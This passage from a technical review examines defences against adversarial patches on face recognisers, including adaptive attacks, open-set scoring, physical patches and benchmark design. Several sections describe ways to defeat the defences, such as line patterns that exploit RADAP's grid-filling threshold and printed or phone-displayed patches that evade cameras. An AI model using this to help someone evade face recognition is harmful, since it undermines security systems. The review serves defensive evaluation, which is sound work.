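| SAC | 30.76 / 14.42 | 90.66 / 88.88 | 79.24 / 69.83 | 88.98 / 85.37 | 21.83 / 26.29 |
| RADAP without grid filling | 91.39 / 16.45 | 92.55 / 71.90 | 87.46 / 4.61 | 92.11 / 61.38 | 78.86 / 26.40 |
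| RADAP with grid filling | 84.72 / 82.85 | 91.28 / 91.15 | 83.55 / 81.81 | 89.97 / 89.76 | 69.79 / 69.75 |

Without grid filling, RADAP loses almost all of its advantage over SAC. It is 2 points ahead on glasses, level on random blobs, and well behind on the other three regions. Training on random shapes helped the segmenter find patches that were not designed to evade it, but gave little protection against patches that were.

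RADAP's segmenter may be easier to fool because it never trained on patterns optimised to evade it. SAC's original training included such patterns. In its designers' adaptive tests, training on them produced most of the improvement over no defence on COCO, but only about a quarter on a set of overhead photographs. Liu, Shen and colleagues added the grid instead. Training RADAP's segmenter on such patterns might reduce the need to cover whole cells, but nobody seems to have tried it.

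With grid filling, the adaptive attack lowers RADAP's accuracy by less than 2 points on every region. Grid filling reduces accuracy by between 1 and 9 points against the ordinary attack, but raises it by 19 points for stickers and 77 for respirators against the adaptive one. If these figures are right, grid filling is well worth using when attackers may have a copy of the defence.

Liu, Shen and colleagues also list DOA and PatchCleanser in their adaptive results, with the same scores as before. This is reasonable for DOA, because the defence is the network itself and the ordinary attack already used its gradients. It is less reasonable for PatchCleanser, which combines the answers for many covered images by hard voting rules. An attack on the recogniser alone does not take those rules into account, and one that did might lower the scores further, although PatchCleanser's guarantee would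 still hold for every certified face.

### Did the attack target the grid?

Liu, Shen and colleagues say that they replaced the threshold on the segmenter's output with a sigmoid. They do not say how they handled the second threshold, the one that decides whether to cover a cell. At least three kinds of test would fit their description:

- They may have optimised the pattern against RADAP without the grid, then added the grid when measuring accuracy. The attack would then have no reason to push any cell below 15 marked pixels.
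- They may have included the grid but left its threshold unchanged. The attacker's gradient through the segmenter would be zero, and the result would be close to an ordinary attack.
- They may have replaced both thresholds with smooth functions, which would be a proper adaptive attack.

The scores with and without the adaptive attack are nearly identical, which fits the first two possibilities at least as well as the third. On random blobs, they differ by 0.04 points, or about three photographs out of some 7,000. The attack that cut accuracy from 78.86% to 26.40% without the grid had almost no effect with it. The grid may be that effective, but the result would be the same if the attack never reached it.

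Even a sigmoid at the second threshold might not be enough. If the attacker uses $\sigma(c-14)$, where *c* is the number of marked pixels in the cell, the slope in a fully marked cell (*c* = 196) is about $10^{-79}$. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds that to zero, so the gradient vanishes just as it did with the hard threshold. The attacker would need a much more gradual curve, or could use a straight-through estimator, which treats the slope as 1 everywhere.

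The printed formula for the first threshold may also be a problem, because it applies a sigmoid directly to the segmenter's output, which is already a probability between 0 and 1. Taken literally, this gives values between 0.5 and 0.73, so it would partly cover every pixel and fully cover none. Such a function might still provide a usable gradient, but it would be a poor substitute for the threshold when computing the output. The large drops for RADAP without the grid show that the attack worked to some extent, but not that it was close to the best possible.

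SAC's score on random blobs is a clearer sign of a weak attack. It rose from 21.83% under the ordinary attack to 26.29% under the adaptive one. An attacker who knows the defence can always reuse the ordinary pattern, so the best adaptive attack is at least as strong. If both tests used the same photographs, the adaptive search missed a working pattern for at least 4% of them, possibly because SAC fails on blobs mainly by covering too much of the face. A pattern that evades the segmenter may reduce the number of marked pixels, leaving more of the face uncovered for the recogniser.

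Liu, Levine and colleagues, who designed SAC, tested it more carefully. They used straight-through estimators at the segmenter's threshold, at the test that decides which squares pass, and where the defence combines squares of different sizes. They also tried two more elaborate attacks, one approximating the search for the acceptance threshold, and kept the most damaging version. With 100 by 100 pixel patches on COCO, SAC's score fell only from 45.0% to 44.0%, whereas LGS fell from 35.2% to 15.9%, close to the undefended detector's 14.4%.

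Their attack probably missed better patterns too, so SAC's scores against patches of any colour are likely to be too high. In a separate test on overhead photographs, SAC became less accurate when they reduced the permitted colour change. A tighter limit cannot make the best possible attack stronger, because every pattern it permits is also permitted under a looser one.

### Patches that exploit the grid's rule

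An attacker who knows the threshold could also choose the patch region to exploit it. For example, eight horizontal lines, each one pixel thick and in a different row of cells, put exactly 14 pixels in every cell. The lines cover 896 pixels, about 7% of the photograph. Even if the segmenter marks every pixel in them, the grid-filling step removes the marks and leaves the pattern visible.

If the attacker adds one pixel to each cell and the segmenter again marks everything correctly, the defence covers the whole photograph. The recogniser then has no face to identify, so the attacker evades recognition without fooling it. Adding the marked pixels to the filled cells would fix the first problem but not the second.

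Nobody seems to have tested either pattern. The lines might fool the recogniser less reliably than a pair of glasses does, and they would be hard to wear, because a small head movement could shift them relative to the grid. But both patterns are possible in the digital tests that produced RADAP's scores. None of RADAP's five test regions is a shape designed around the grid, so the results are weak evidence of how well it would hold against an attacker who can choose one.

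### Attacks described as stronger

Liu, Shen and colleagues also tested RADAP against three attack algorithms that its segmenter was not trained on. They describe all three as stronger than projected gradient descent. The table gives RADAP's accuracy in per cent, without and then with grid filling.

| Patch region | Projected gradient descent | Auto-PGD | TAP | RSTAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 91.39 / 84.72 | 91.66 / 85.69 | 89.96 / 84.61 | 90.90 / 84.68 |
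| Sticker | 92.55 / 91.28 | 92.90 / 91.91 | 92.46 / 91.31 | 92.49 / 91.31 |
| Respirator | 87.46 / 83.55 | 88.49 / 84.51 | 87.40 / 82.99 | 87.39 / 83.18 |
| Random rectangles | 92.11 / 89.97 | 92.36 / 90.73 | 92.05 / 90.01 | 92.00 / 90.04 |
| Random blobs | 78.86 / 69.79 | 79.87 / 71.12 | 78.13 / 69.39 | 78.37 / 69.82 |

The scores are very stable, but Auto-PGD, which the paper labels APGDAP, was not a stronger attack than the default. RADAP was more accurate under Auto-PGD than under the default attack on every region, with and without the grid. The five rival defences also scored higher under Auto-PGD in 24 of 25 cases. The exception was SAC on respirators, which scored 0.10 points lower.

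Auto-PGD might have been weak against the defences that alter the photograph first because its patterns, though stronger against the undefended recogniser, survived the alteration less well. That cannot explain why it was also weak against DOA, which has no separate defence step, so Auto-PGD's settings may have been poor.

None of these tests combined a new algorithm with knowledge of the defence. The published results for adaptive attacks cover only evasion by projected gradient descent against one recogniser. An adaptive impersonator would have to expose enough of the pattern to pass for a particular person, which may be harder than evasion, but no one has measured this for RADAP.

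### Later tests of defences that find the patch

No other group seems to have published an adaptive test of RADAP since the journal version appeared in 2025. The broadest recent comparison is *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, which found that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing defences. Defences with complex or random models, and those based on general properties of patches, held up relatively well.

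Some of that advantage may come from the difficulty of attacking such systems thoroughly. An attack on a random defence has to average over many runs, and a slow defence lengthens every step. In the same benchmark, *PAD* took about 30 seconds per image, so an attack with 100 steps would take at least 50 minutes for each photograph. A tester with limited computing time may stop early and report the defence as robust.

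An attacker may not need the segmenter's gradients. *IAP*, the 2025 attack that makes patches hard for people to see, prepared its patterns using only the classifier and then tested them against six defences. It succeeded every time against SAC, while the best of the other attacks succeeded in 11.6% of cases. The SAC paper had suggested training the segmenter on fainter patches to protect against such attacks. For RADAP, whose segmenter was already trained at a cap of 0.3, a useful first test would be to run *IAP* with the grid-filling step switched on and count how many cells stay uncovered.

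## Do closed-set results carry over to other recognisers, open-set systems and real cameras?

RADAP's patch segmenter works about as well on recognisers it never trained against, but its results vary more in open-set systems. On one compact open-set network, the system matched 84% of faces with adversarial glasses to their wearers, but only 66% of those with a respirator. Nobody seems to have published an accuracy for RADAP, SAC, DOA or PatchCleanser on people wearing printed patches, so we don't know how well their closed-set scores predict performance with real cameras.

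### Recognisers the segmenter did not train against

Liu and colleagues trained RADAP's segmenter on attacks against a single closed-set MobileFaceNet, then attacked three other closed-set recognisers. One, Swin-T, is a transformer, so its gradients could produce a different kind of noise. The table gives robust accuracy under evasion, without the grid-filling step.

| Recogniser | Clean | Glasses | Sticker | Respirator | Random rectangles | Random blobs |
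|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileFaceNet (used in training) | 94.00% | 91.39% | 92.55% | 87.46% | 92.11% | 78.86% |
| IResNet50 | 95.13% | 93.87% | 93.89% | 89.95% | 93.73% | 83.78% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 94.48% | 92.27% | 92.96% | 88.51% | 92.48% | 81.12% |
| Swin-T | 92.41% | 91.25% | 91.51% | 87.06% | 91.07% | 80.88% |

Glasses lowered Swin-T's accuracy by 1.2 percentage points compared with clean faces, and MobileFaceNet's by 2.6, so there is no sign that the segmenter learned a texture specific to MobileFaceNet. The attacks on Swin-T were not weak, since with PatchCleanser it identified only 0.43% of faces with glasses.

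These scores also depend on training the recogniser on partly covered faces, so an ordinarily trained recogniser with the segmenter added would probably score lower. Grid filling also lowers Swin-T's accuracy on clean faces by about one point. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the grid protects these three recognisers from adaptive attacks.

### From a list of names to a threshold

Liu and colleagues score open-set systems by the true acceptance rate (TAR) at a false acceptance rate of 0.001. If *s* is the similarity of two photographs' features and *τ* is the threshold for a match, then

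$$\Pr[s\ge\tau\mid\text{different people}]=0.001,\qquad \mathrm{TAR}=\Pr[s\ge\tau\mid\text{same person}]$$

The left equation sets the threshold, and TAR is the share of same-person pairs whose scores reach it. Under an evasion attack, a higher TAR means a better defence.

TAR and closed-set accuracy measure different things, so 84% on one can't be compared with 91% on the other. Suppose the threshold is 0.40, and a partly covered face has a similarity of 0.35 to its owner's stored photograph and at most 0.20 to anyone else's. A closed-set system, which picks the closest person on a list, would name the owner correctly, but an open-set system would reject the match. If the similarity were 0.45 to the owner and 0.50 to someone else, the closed-set system would name the wrong person, while the open-set system would still accept the owner. TAR also rises if the operator tolerates more false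 acceptances, even with the same defence.

### RADAP in open-set systems

Liu and colleagues applied the segmenter to five open-set systems without retraining it. They trained the recognisers on MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of celebrity photographs, and tested them on LFW. Three use MobileFaceNet with different training losses (ArcFace, MagFace and MV Softmax), and the other two use larger networks with MV Softmax. Each cell gives the TAR, in per cent, for RADAP without grid filling, SAC and LGS, in that order.

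| System | Glasses | Respirator | Random blobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileFaceNet, ArcFace | 83.93 / 0.00 / 32.83 | 66.30 / 37.83 / 50.40 | 90.16 / 0.00 / 79.50 |
| MobileFaceNet, MagFace | 79.63 / 0.66 / 29.43 | 72.10 / 56.06 / 57.03 | 89.36 / 0.00 / 79.90 |
| MobileFaceNet, MV Softmax | 85.13 / 0.33 / 42.16 | 70.10 / 56.33 / 57.53 | 89.86 / 0.00 / 81.40 |
| IResNet50, MV Softmax | 97.93 / 6.46 / 73.66 | 92.80 / 81.80 / 74.26 | 97.50 / 0.20 / 91.96 |
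| Swin-T, MV Softmax | 98.83 / 2.23 / 97.10 | 95.56 / 85.76 / 92.86 | 97.96 / 0.00 / 97.03 |

RADAP's clean TAR is between 98.20% and 99.66%. It loses at most about one point on stickers, so the segmenter is also useful beyond closed-set recognition.

However, the shapes rank differently by difficulty in open-set systems. RADAP did worst against random blobs in the closed set, but it does worst against the respirator in all five open-set systems. SAC beat LGS by 66 points on respirators in the closed set, but LGS is ahead on four of the five open-set systems. A designer could not have used closed-set results to choose between SAC and LGS for an open-set system.

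SAC's near-zero scores on glasses and blobs fit the earlier explanation that its squares hide too much of the face. The uncovered part may still match the right person better than the other 99 on a list, but not closely enough to pass a fixed threshold.

The choice of network affects RADAP's score more than the choice of training loss. With MV Softmax as the loss, replacing MobileFaceNet with IResNet50 raises the score on respirators from 70.10% to 92.80%, whereas scores for the three losses on MobileFaceNet differ by less than six points. Larger networks may recognise covered faces better, or the attacks on them may have been weaker. It is hard to tell which, because Liu and colleagues give no undefended score or true-region ceiling for these systems. On Swin-T, even JPEG compression keeps 91.00% of matches with glasses, so RADAP's 98.83% is much less impressive.

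The percentages are consistent with a test on LFW's standard list of 3,000 same-person pairs, which would give 83.93% a sampling error of about 1.3 points either way. If the threshold came from the 3,000 different-person pairs on that list, it depends on the three most similar pairs, so a few unusual pairs could shift every score for a system. TAR does not measure RADAP's protection against open-set impersonation, because a successful impersonation is a false acceptance. RADAP's protection against open-set adaptive attacks is also unmeasured.

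### Attackers who do not know the system

An attacker at a real gate will rarely have a copy of the gate's recogniser. Tong and colleagues tested attackers who knew neither the network's design nor its training data, and who instead optimised their patterns on a combination of four other networks. The table gives the evasion success rates without any defence.

| Change to the photograph | VGGFace, closed set | VGGFace, open set | FaceNet, closed set | FaceNet, open set |
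|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 23% | 79% | 13% | 54% |
| Stickers | 5% | 56% | 1% | 13% |
| Face mask | 26% | 67% | 30% | 62% |
| Faint noise over the whole image | 40% | 26% | 83% | 55% |

Every accessory works better against the open-set systems, while whole-image noise works worse. One possible reason is that an open-set evader only has to push the similarity below a threshold and doesn't need another person to outscore him. Another is that the closed-set networks had 150 training photographs of each person, while the open-set systems compared each face with a single stored photograph. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

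The success rate also counts faces that the system would have rejected without a patch. Such rejections cannot explain most of the 79%, because whole-image noise, measured the same way, reached only 26% on VGGFace. Success also depends on the attacker's resources. With a single substitute network, glasses and stickers usually succeeded only about 20% of the time.

The gap between closed-set and open-set results is also wide when an attacker with full knowledge of the network must make one pattern work on 20 photographs. On ArcFace101, glasses succeeded in 2% of closed-set cases and 65% of open-set cases, while stickers succeeded in 0% of closed-set cases and 97% of open-set cases. A closed-set test could therefore lead a designer to dismiss reusable stickers as harmless. When the attacker had no knowledge of the system, accessories mostly succeeded in less than 10% of open-set impersonation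 attempts. Tong and colleagues tested DOA only on closed-set recognisers, so its effect on these open-set figures is unknown.

### Do digital tests overstate the threat?

Tong and colleagues argue that digital tests are harsher than real ones, because a printed patch has to satisfy more constraints. Wu and colleagues give a formula for attacks in three-dimensional scenes in *Embodied Active Defense* that helps make the argument exact. Let *v* be a view of the face, including its pose, distance and lighting, and let $\ell(p,v)$ be the loss that pattern *p* causes in that view. Then

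$$\max_p\ \mathbb{E}_v\big[\ell(p,v)\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_v\Big[\max_p\ \ell(p,v)\Big]$$

The wearer of a printed patch has to choose one pattern for all views, while a digital attacker can fit a new pattern to every photograph. The printed attack can therefore never do more damage on average than the digital one, provided that both attackers face the same views and patch regions and that the digital attacker may use every colour the printer can produce.

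RADAP's tests do not meet these conditions because they use a colour cap and flat, aligned accessories. When a person wearing real glasses turns their head, one side of the frame narrows and the other may vanish, which creates a patch region that the digital test never included. Shadows and glare also change the colours, and the camera blurs them.

The inequality also concerns the best possible attack on the whole system. In most digital tests, the attack targets only the recogniser, and the segmenter finds the resulting noise. Printing and blur could remove some of that noise but leave a coarser pattern that still fools the recogniser. In that case, a printed patch would beat the defence even though its digital original had failed. Nobody has measured how often this happens on faces.

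Digital tests omit some things that help the defender, which makes their results too pessimistic. For example, many real systems run anti-spoofing checks, which look for signs that the camera is seeing a photograph or a disguise instead of a live face. According to *Face De-Identification*, these checks limit flat accessories, which are also less effective against commercial systems.

Physical tests are hard to repeat because pose and lighting vary from one person to the next. *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* (2022) proposes simulating them with a 3D face model, which lets the tester set the pose and physical conditions. Attacks optimised with this simulator became more effective both in simulation and in physical trials. Defences tested only on flat, frontal photographs have not been tested against such attacks.

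### Recent attacks in front of cameras

*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) reports one of the larger recent physical tests. Ten people wore GaP, a printed grey forehead patch, and walked towards a camera indoors and outdoors while moving their heads by up to 15 degrees. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of the video frames, depending on the lighting and on which set of other faces the system searched. FaceNet, which was not used to design the patch, misidentified them in 92% to 99% of frames.

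In digital tests, the same method had succeeded on 69% to 81% of photograph pairs with ArcFace and about 86% with FaceNet, so the printed patch had the higher figure for FaceNet. This doesn't refute the inequality, because the video test counted frames in which someone else was the closest match, while the digital test counted pairs that fell below a threshold. The paper also gives no error rate for the same people filmed without the patch. Still, the result is a reason not to discount a digital score on the assumption that printing will weaken the attack.

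GaP is a rectangle, a shape RADAP tested every defence against, but its pattern is smooth and was made without following gradients. A simpler patch, an unoptimised piece of another person's forehead, defeated FaceNet in 68% of digital pairs from LFW. A segmenter that detects gradient noise might miss both patches, but the paper did not test any defences.

An attacker can avoid printing a patch by showing it on a phone screen. Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, had five volunteers hold a phone showing a pattern near the mouth, in front of a commercial face recognition camera. Their two versions of the attack prevented correct recognition in 48% and 56% of trials, compared with 24% to 28% for three earlier attacks shown in the same way. The camera still recognised people when the phone showed a blank screen or a random pattern, so hiding part of the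 face was not enough. With only five volunteers and 25 trials each, the results are weak evidence of how well the attack would work for other people. Leonenkova and colleagues did not test any defence, and no digital training set in this literature includes patches shown on a glowing screen.

*Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) describes other recent attacks that change the patch region more radically: patterns projected onto the face as light, and 3D-printed textured surfaces that can get past anti-spoofing checks as well as the recogniser. If a projected pattern covers most of the face, even a perfect segmenter would leave the recogniser with little usable face area. Such attacks often need special equipment or a design made for one person, which makes them less practical than a sticker.

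### Attacks and goals that defences have not met

*IAP* uses nearly invisible patches with the full range of colours, two features that RADAP's tests lack. Its digital patches made four closed-set recognisers trained on VGG Face output the attacker's chosen identity in 94.5% to 99.4% of attempts. In a user study, 28 participants picked out the altered photograph in only 4.2% of cases.

The paper tested defences on ImageNet photographs instead of faces. The attack succeeded in 78.6% of cases against Jedi, the most resistant defence, and in 99.8% against DIFFender. Printed versions succeeded in about 70% of cases on objects seen from different angles. These results make the lack of evidence on face impersonation with faint patterns serious, but they don't show how well RADAP, whose segmenter was trained on fairly faint patterns, would do.

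The face recognition challenge at the 2025 International Joint Conference on Biometrics tested new attacks more systematically. The organisers gave the teams examples of ten attacks and tested their systems on four (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*). One of the four, which places noise in small local areas, was also among the ten, although the organisers call all four unseen. All the attacks were digital, and none used a wearable accessory.

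A plain grid of black lines was the hardest attack to detect. One team's detector scored 0.989 overall, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, but only 0.773 on the grid. The grid is not optimised against any network, so it contains no adversarial noise for the detector to find. The grid also defeated the winning recogniser in 71% of evasion attempts, compared with 41% for the local noise and 14% for another gradient attack. This fits RADAP's finding that recognisers need training on partly hidden faces, whatever is hiding them.

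For the winning recogniser, changing the goal from evasion to impersonation cut the success of the two gradient attacks to 20% and 6%. In Tremoço and colleagues' table, the same attacks achieved more for impersonation (47%) than for evasion (41%) on one entry, an adversarially trained network, although they write that evasion was more damaging for every team. That network also made many errors on clean photographs, so the result is weak evidence about adversarial training, but it does show that an open-set tester has to measure both goals.

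### Defences tested on physical patches

The clearest test of defences with a printed patch used object detectors. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* found in 2025 that defences that worked digitally generally worked on the printed patch too, and that LGS effectively removed it. The exception was *PAD*, which found the patches but also tended to mark people as patches, a fault that a purely digital ranking had not revealed. The detector's average precision under attack rose from 60% to 85% as the distance grew to nine metres, and the defences worked better in brighter light. A score from a single camera position could therefore make a defence look better or worse than it is.

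A patch's shape and size can still defeat defences in the physical world. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) found that patch size affected how well defences for person detectors worked, then tested them against clothing covered in an adversarial pattern. One set of clothes defeated several of the defences in physical tests. Clothing covers a much larger share of a person than glasses do of a face, so the closest parallel in face recognition is probably a respirator or a full face mask.

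For face recognition, the physical evidence on defences consists mostly of example images. *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* shows DIFFender removing both noisy and natural-looking physical patches, but its accuracy figures for face recognition come from LFW photographs. Of those figures, the results against RHDE, where SAC and Jedi barely helped, may best indicate how defences would perform with a real camera. RHDE comes from *Adversarial Sticker* (2021) and uses existing stickers, so printing cannot distort the pattern.

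## How should a closed-set benchmark test generalisation to new shapes and goals?

To test whether a defence generalises, a benchmark should keep whole shape families out of the defence's training and tuning, and report a separate score for each shape and attacker goal. It should also include attacks optimised against the defence, because these can change which defence ranks higher. Averaged over RADAP's five kinds of patch region, RADAP without grid filling identified 88.47% of faces under the ordinary evasion attack, and SAC identified 62.29%. When the attacker could also optimise against the defence, SAC identified 56.07% and this version of RADAP identified 36.15%.

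### Choosing the shapes to hold out

Research on general image classification faced a similar problem earlier. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, adversarially trained 48 networks on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs and tested them with eight attacks. (This is Daniel Kang, not the Kang of DIFFender.) Their benchmark has six test attacks, including simulated fog and snow, elastic warping and a wavy texture called Gabor noise, and they ask designers not to train on any of them.

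They score a defence against attack *A* at six attack sizes $\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_6$:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\epsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\epsilon_k)}$$

Acc is the defence's accuracy under the attack. ATA is the best accuracy the researchers reached by training a standard network against that attack. A score of 100 means that the defence is as accurate against an unfamiliar attack as a network trained on it.

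The table shows what happened when they trained networks against changes to every pixel, with different limits on the size of the change.

| Largest change in training (scale 0 to 255) | Clean accuracy | Score on the training attack | Average score on the six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
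| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

A designer who looked only at the training attack would choose a limit of 16, which does almost five points worse on the held-out attacks than a limit of 4. The same could happen to a patch defence tuned only on rectangles. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) is a later paper on this problem.

Kang and colleagues chose attacks that alter images in ways the usual training attacks do not. The held-out patch families should likewise include features that the training family lacks, such as thin outlines, several separate pieces or a large solid area, rather than just new rectangles in new positions.

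The held-out shapes also need optimised patterns inside them. In the ImageNet experiments, random fog and snow hardly affected the classifiers, while optimised versions caused confident errors. A blank patch of the same shape is still a useful control because it shows how many errors come from hiding part of the face.

Two families can have different names and still produce similar regions. Testers can check this by measuring how much each test region *M* overlaps with the most similar training region *M′*:

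$$J(M,M')=\frac{|M\cap M'|}{|M\cup M'|}$$

The measure is 1 for identical regions and 0 for regions that share no pixels. A circle and a square of equal area with the same centre score about 0.83, so circles are an easy test for a defence trained on squares. No solid rectangle scores above 0.39 against the 80 by 30 pixel eyeglass frame from the earlier examples. A high overlap shows that the shape is hardly new. The test may still be easy when the overlap is low, since a segmenter may rely on texture.

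RADAP's segmenter trained on random blobs, so results on them do not measure generalisation to new shapes. On the four families that were new to the segmenter, the average was 90.88% and the lowest score was 87.46%, on the respirator.

### Changing one property at a time

To isolate the effect of a patch's outline, testers can draw different shapes with the same number of pixels. In a photograph of 112 by 112 pixels, each of these regions contains exactly 816 pixels:

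- a solid rectangle of 24 by 34 pixels
- an 80 by 30 frame with edges 4 pixels thick
- three rectangles of 16 by 17 pixels each

Comparing the solid rectangle with the frame tests the effect of a thin outline, and comparing it with the three small rectangles tests the effect of splitting the patch. The cap on colour change, the attack algorithm and the number of steps should stay the same.

Position is harder to control, because a rectangle and a frame with the same centre still cover different features. The rectangle hides the bridge of the nose, while the frame runs around the eyes. Testers can move each shape to many positions and average the results, or choose positions where covering the true region leaves the same number of faces recognisable for both shapes. Any remaining differences are then less likely to come from how important the hidden features are.

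To test the effect of area alone, testers can enlarge or shrink one shape without changing its proportions. A half-size copy of the frame measures 40 by 15 pixels, has edges 2 pixels thick and contains 204 pixels, a quarter of the original area. Doubling the original area would make the frame 113 pixels wide, one pixel too wide for the photograph. Thickening the edges instead would add area without widening the frame, but would also make it more like a solid rectangle.

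The range of sizes matters because a defence can seem to work at one size and fail at another. Kang and colleagues found that a network trained against one kind of pixel change seemed to resist small elastic warps but failed against larger ones. They set their smallest attack size at the largest that an adversarially trained network handles almost as well as clean images. Their largest size is the first that pushes that network's accuracy below 25% or confuses people. For patches, testers could stop enlarging a shape when accuracy falls below 25% even with the patch's true region covered, because beyond that point the result mostly measures missing facial information.

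A test of a new goal should likewise change only the loss, from evasion to impersonation, and keep the region, the cap and the starting image the same. Starting the impersonation from the target's own features changes the texture as well as the goal, so the tester can run that as a separate test.

### Training families against test families

One defence trained on one shape gives a single row of results. A full table has a row for each training family and a column for each test family. Let $A_{ij}$ be robust accuracy after training on family *i* and testing on family *j*. The loss from training on the wrong family is

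$$G_{ij}=A_{jj}-A_{ij}$$

Here $A_{jj}$ is the accuracy of the same defence when trained on the test family. Like ATA in the ImageNet benchmark, it is meant to distinguish a hard test from a failure to generalise.

Liu and colleagues published enough results to calculate this loss in two directions. With the plain segmentation loss, training on rectangles instead of blobs made results on blobs 12.89 percentage points worse, while training on blobs instead of rectangles made results on rectangles only 0.06 points worse. Generalisation can therefore work well in one direction and poorly in the other, which a table with one row would not show. With the edge-weighted loss, results were 1.29 points worse on blobs and 0.01 points worse on rectangles.

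FACESEC's results for DOA are not enough for this calculation, because Tong and colleagues give no score for the training rectangles or for networks trained on glasses, stickers or face masks. A network that failed on face masks might have failed even if it had been trained on them.

With five shape families and two attacker goals, there are ten ways to train a defence and ten ways to test it, so a full table has 100 cells. RADAP's results with the edge-weighted loss fill 15 of them. They cover two segmenters trained for evasion, one on rectangles and one on blobs, and only the blob-trained one has impersonation scores.

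A full table takes a lot of computation but is feasible. With 1,600 test photographs and 100 attack steps, each cell takes 160,000 gradient computations, so 100 cells take 16 million for one defence and one recogniser. This total is for adaptive attacks, which testers must run separately for each trained version. Ordinary attacks target only the recogniser, so testers can reuse ten sets of attacked photographs for every defence that uses the same recogniser.

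Testers with less computing time could train on four families and test on the fifth, repeating this until each family has been held out once. This is closer to how a sensible designer would build a defence, because training isn't limited to a single shape, but testers would learn less about which training shapes help against which others. Training on more variety may also not be enough, since Kang and colleagues found that training against more attacks did not easily improve results on unforeseen ones.

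### Tuning, advance information and the recogniser

A shape is unseen only if the designer uses it neither to train the defence nor to choose its settings. These settings include SAC's list of square sizes, PatchCleanser's cover size, and the number of cells in RADAP's grid filling. A benchmark therefore needs separate groups of shapes for training, choosing settings and testing. For example, a designer could train on rectangles, choose settings on random polygons and circles, and freeze the defence before anyone tests it on glasses, stickers and a respirator.

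Liu and colleagues do not report using separate shapes to choose RADAP's grid size. If they chose it using the five test regions, grid filling's published scores may be slightly higher than its scores would be on a new shape.

All the designers should also receive the same information about the attacker. PatchCleanser needs a limit on the patch's size, and one variant of SAC needs the number of patches. Testers could announce that patches may cover up to 30% of the photograph and have up to three pieces, then let each designer decide how to use this. A separate test with larger patches would show what happens when the announced limits are wrong.

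One model is the 2025 face recognition challenge, in which Tremoço and colleagues kept the test photographs private and did not tell the teams the attacks' distribution or parameters. But one of the four test attacks was also on the list of training attacks, so a benchmark with a secret test set still needs a check for overlap between training and test attacks.

The choice of recogniser can change the result as much as the choice of defence. This table shows SAC's average over RADAP's five regions with three versions of MobileFaceNet, and how far each average falls below RADAP's 88.47%.

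| Recogniser used with SAC | SAC's average | RADAP's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 44.92% | 43.55 points |
| Trained with Cutout's rectangles | 62.29% | 26.18 points |
| Trained with blobs cut out, as in RADAP | 63.94% | 24.53 points |

Only the last row fairly compares the two ways of covering patches. The main comparison in RADAP uses the Cutout version of the recogniser for SAC. This happens to make little difference, but using an ordinary recogniser for SAC would have added 19 points to RADAP's lead.

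DOA cannot use an identical recogniser, because its training changes the recogniser's weights. Testers can start every version from the same weights and report DOA both with and without training on partly covered faces. The covered areas in this training should also exclude the held-out shapes, because a recogniser trained on faces with glasses-shaped gaps, for example, has already been trained on part of the test.

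### What to record for each photograph

The most useful record is the name the system returns for each photograph under each shape, goal and attack. Testers can use these names to calculate robust accuracy, the target success rate and the share of photographs given a third person's name. They should also publish accuracy on clean faces and the true-region ceiling for each shape.

Because a successful impersonation is also an evasion, a photograph should count as protected only if it survives both attacks. Let $r_{ikg}$ be 1 if the system names the wearer correctly in photograph *i* under shape *k* and goal *g*, and 0 otherwise. Over *n* photographs, robust accuracy for shape *k* is then

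$$A_k=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{g}\,r_{ikg}$$

For RADAP on random blobs, this lowers robust accuracy from 78.86% to at most 78.79%. The exact figure depends on whether the two attacks fooled the system on the same photographs, which Liu and colleagues do not report.

Testers also need to run an adaptive attack for every shape and both goals, and to use the ordinary pattern instead whenever it does more damage. For SAC on random blobs, this would lower the adaptive score from 26.29% to at most 21.83%.

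Even a careful tester may miss a strong attack. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write that other researchers quickly show most proposed defences to be incorrect, and think a large part of the reason is that security is difficult to evaluate. A benchmark should therefore stay open to new attacks after publication. If it counts a photograph as protected only when every submitted attack has failed on it, new attacks can lower a defence's score, but even a weak one can't raise it.

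### Average, worst shape and worst case for each photograph

The table summarises RADAP's evasion results on MobileFaceNet. Each average weights the five regions equally. The adaptive columns use the lower of the ordinary and adaptive scores for each region.

| Defence | Average, ordinary attack | Worst shape, ordinary attack | Average, adaptive attack | Worst shape, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
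| LGS | 39.73% | 13.35% | 16.24% | 0.00% |
| SAC | 62.29% | 21.83% | 56.07% | 14.42% |
| RADAP without grid filling | 88.47% | 78.86% | 36.15% | 4.61% |
| RADAP with grid filling | 83.86% | 69.79% | 83.06% | 69.75% |

SAC identified at least 79% of faces with stickers, rectangles or a respirator and at most 31% with glasses or blobs, so its average of 62.29% describes none of these results well. An attacker who knew this would avoid stickers, which makes the worst-shape score a better guide to the risk. The average also depends on which shapes the tester includes. Adding two more kinds of compact sticker would raise SAC's average without improving the defence.

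The combined score in the 2025 challenge had the same problem. The entry that came last overall for robust recognition scored best on the black grid, one of the two hardest attacks for the winner.

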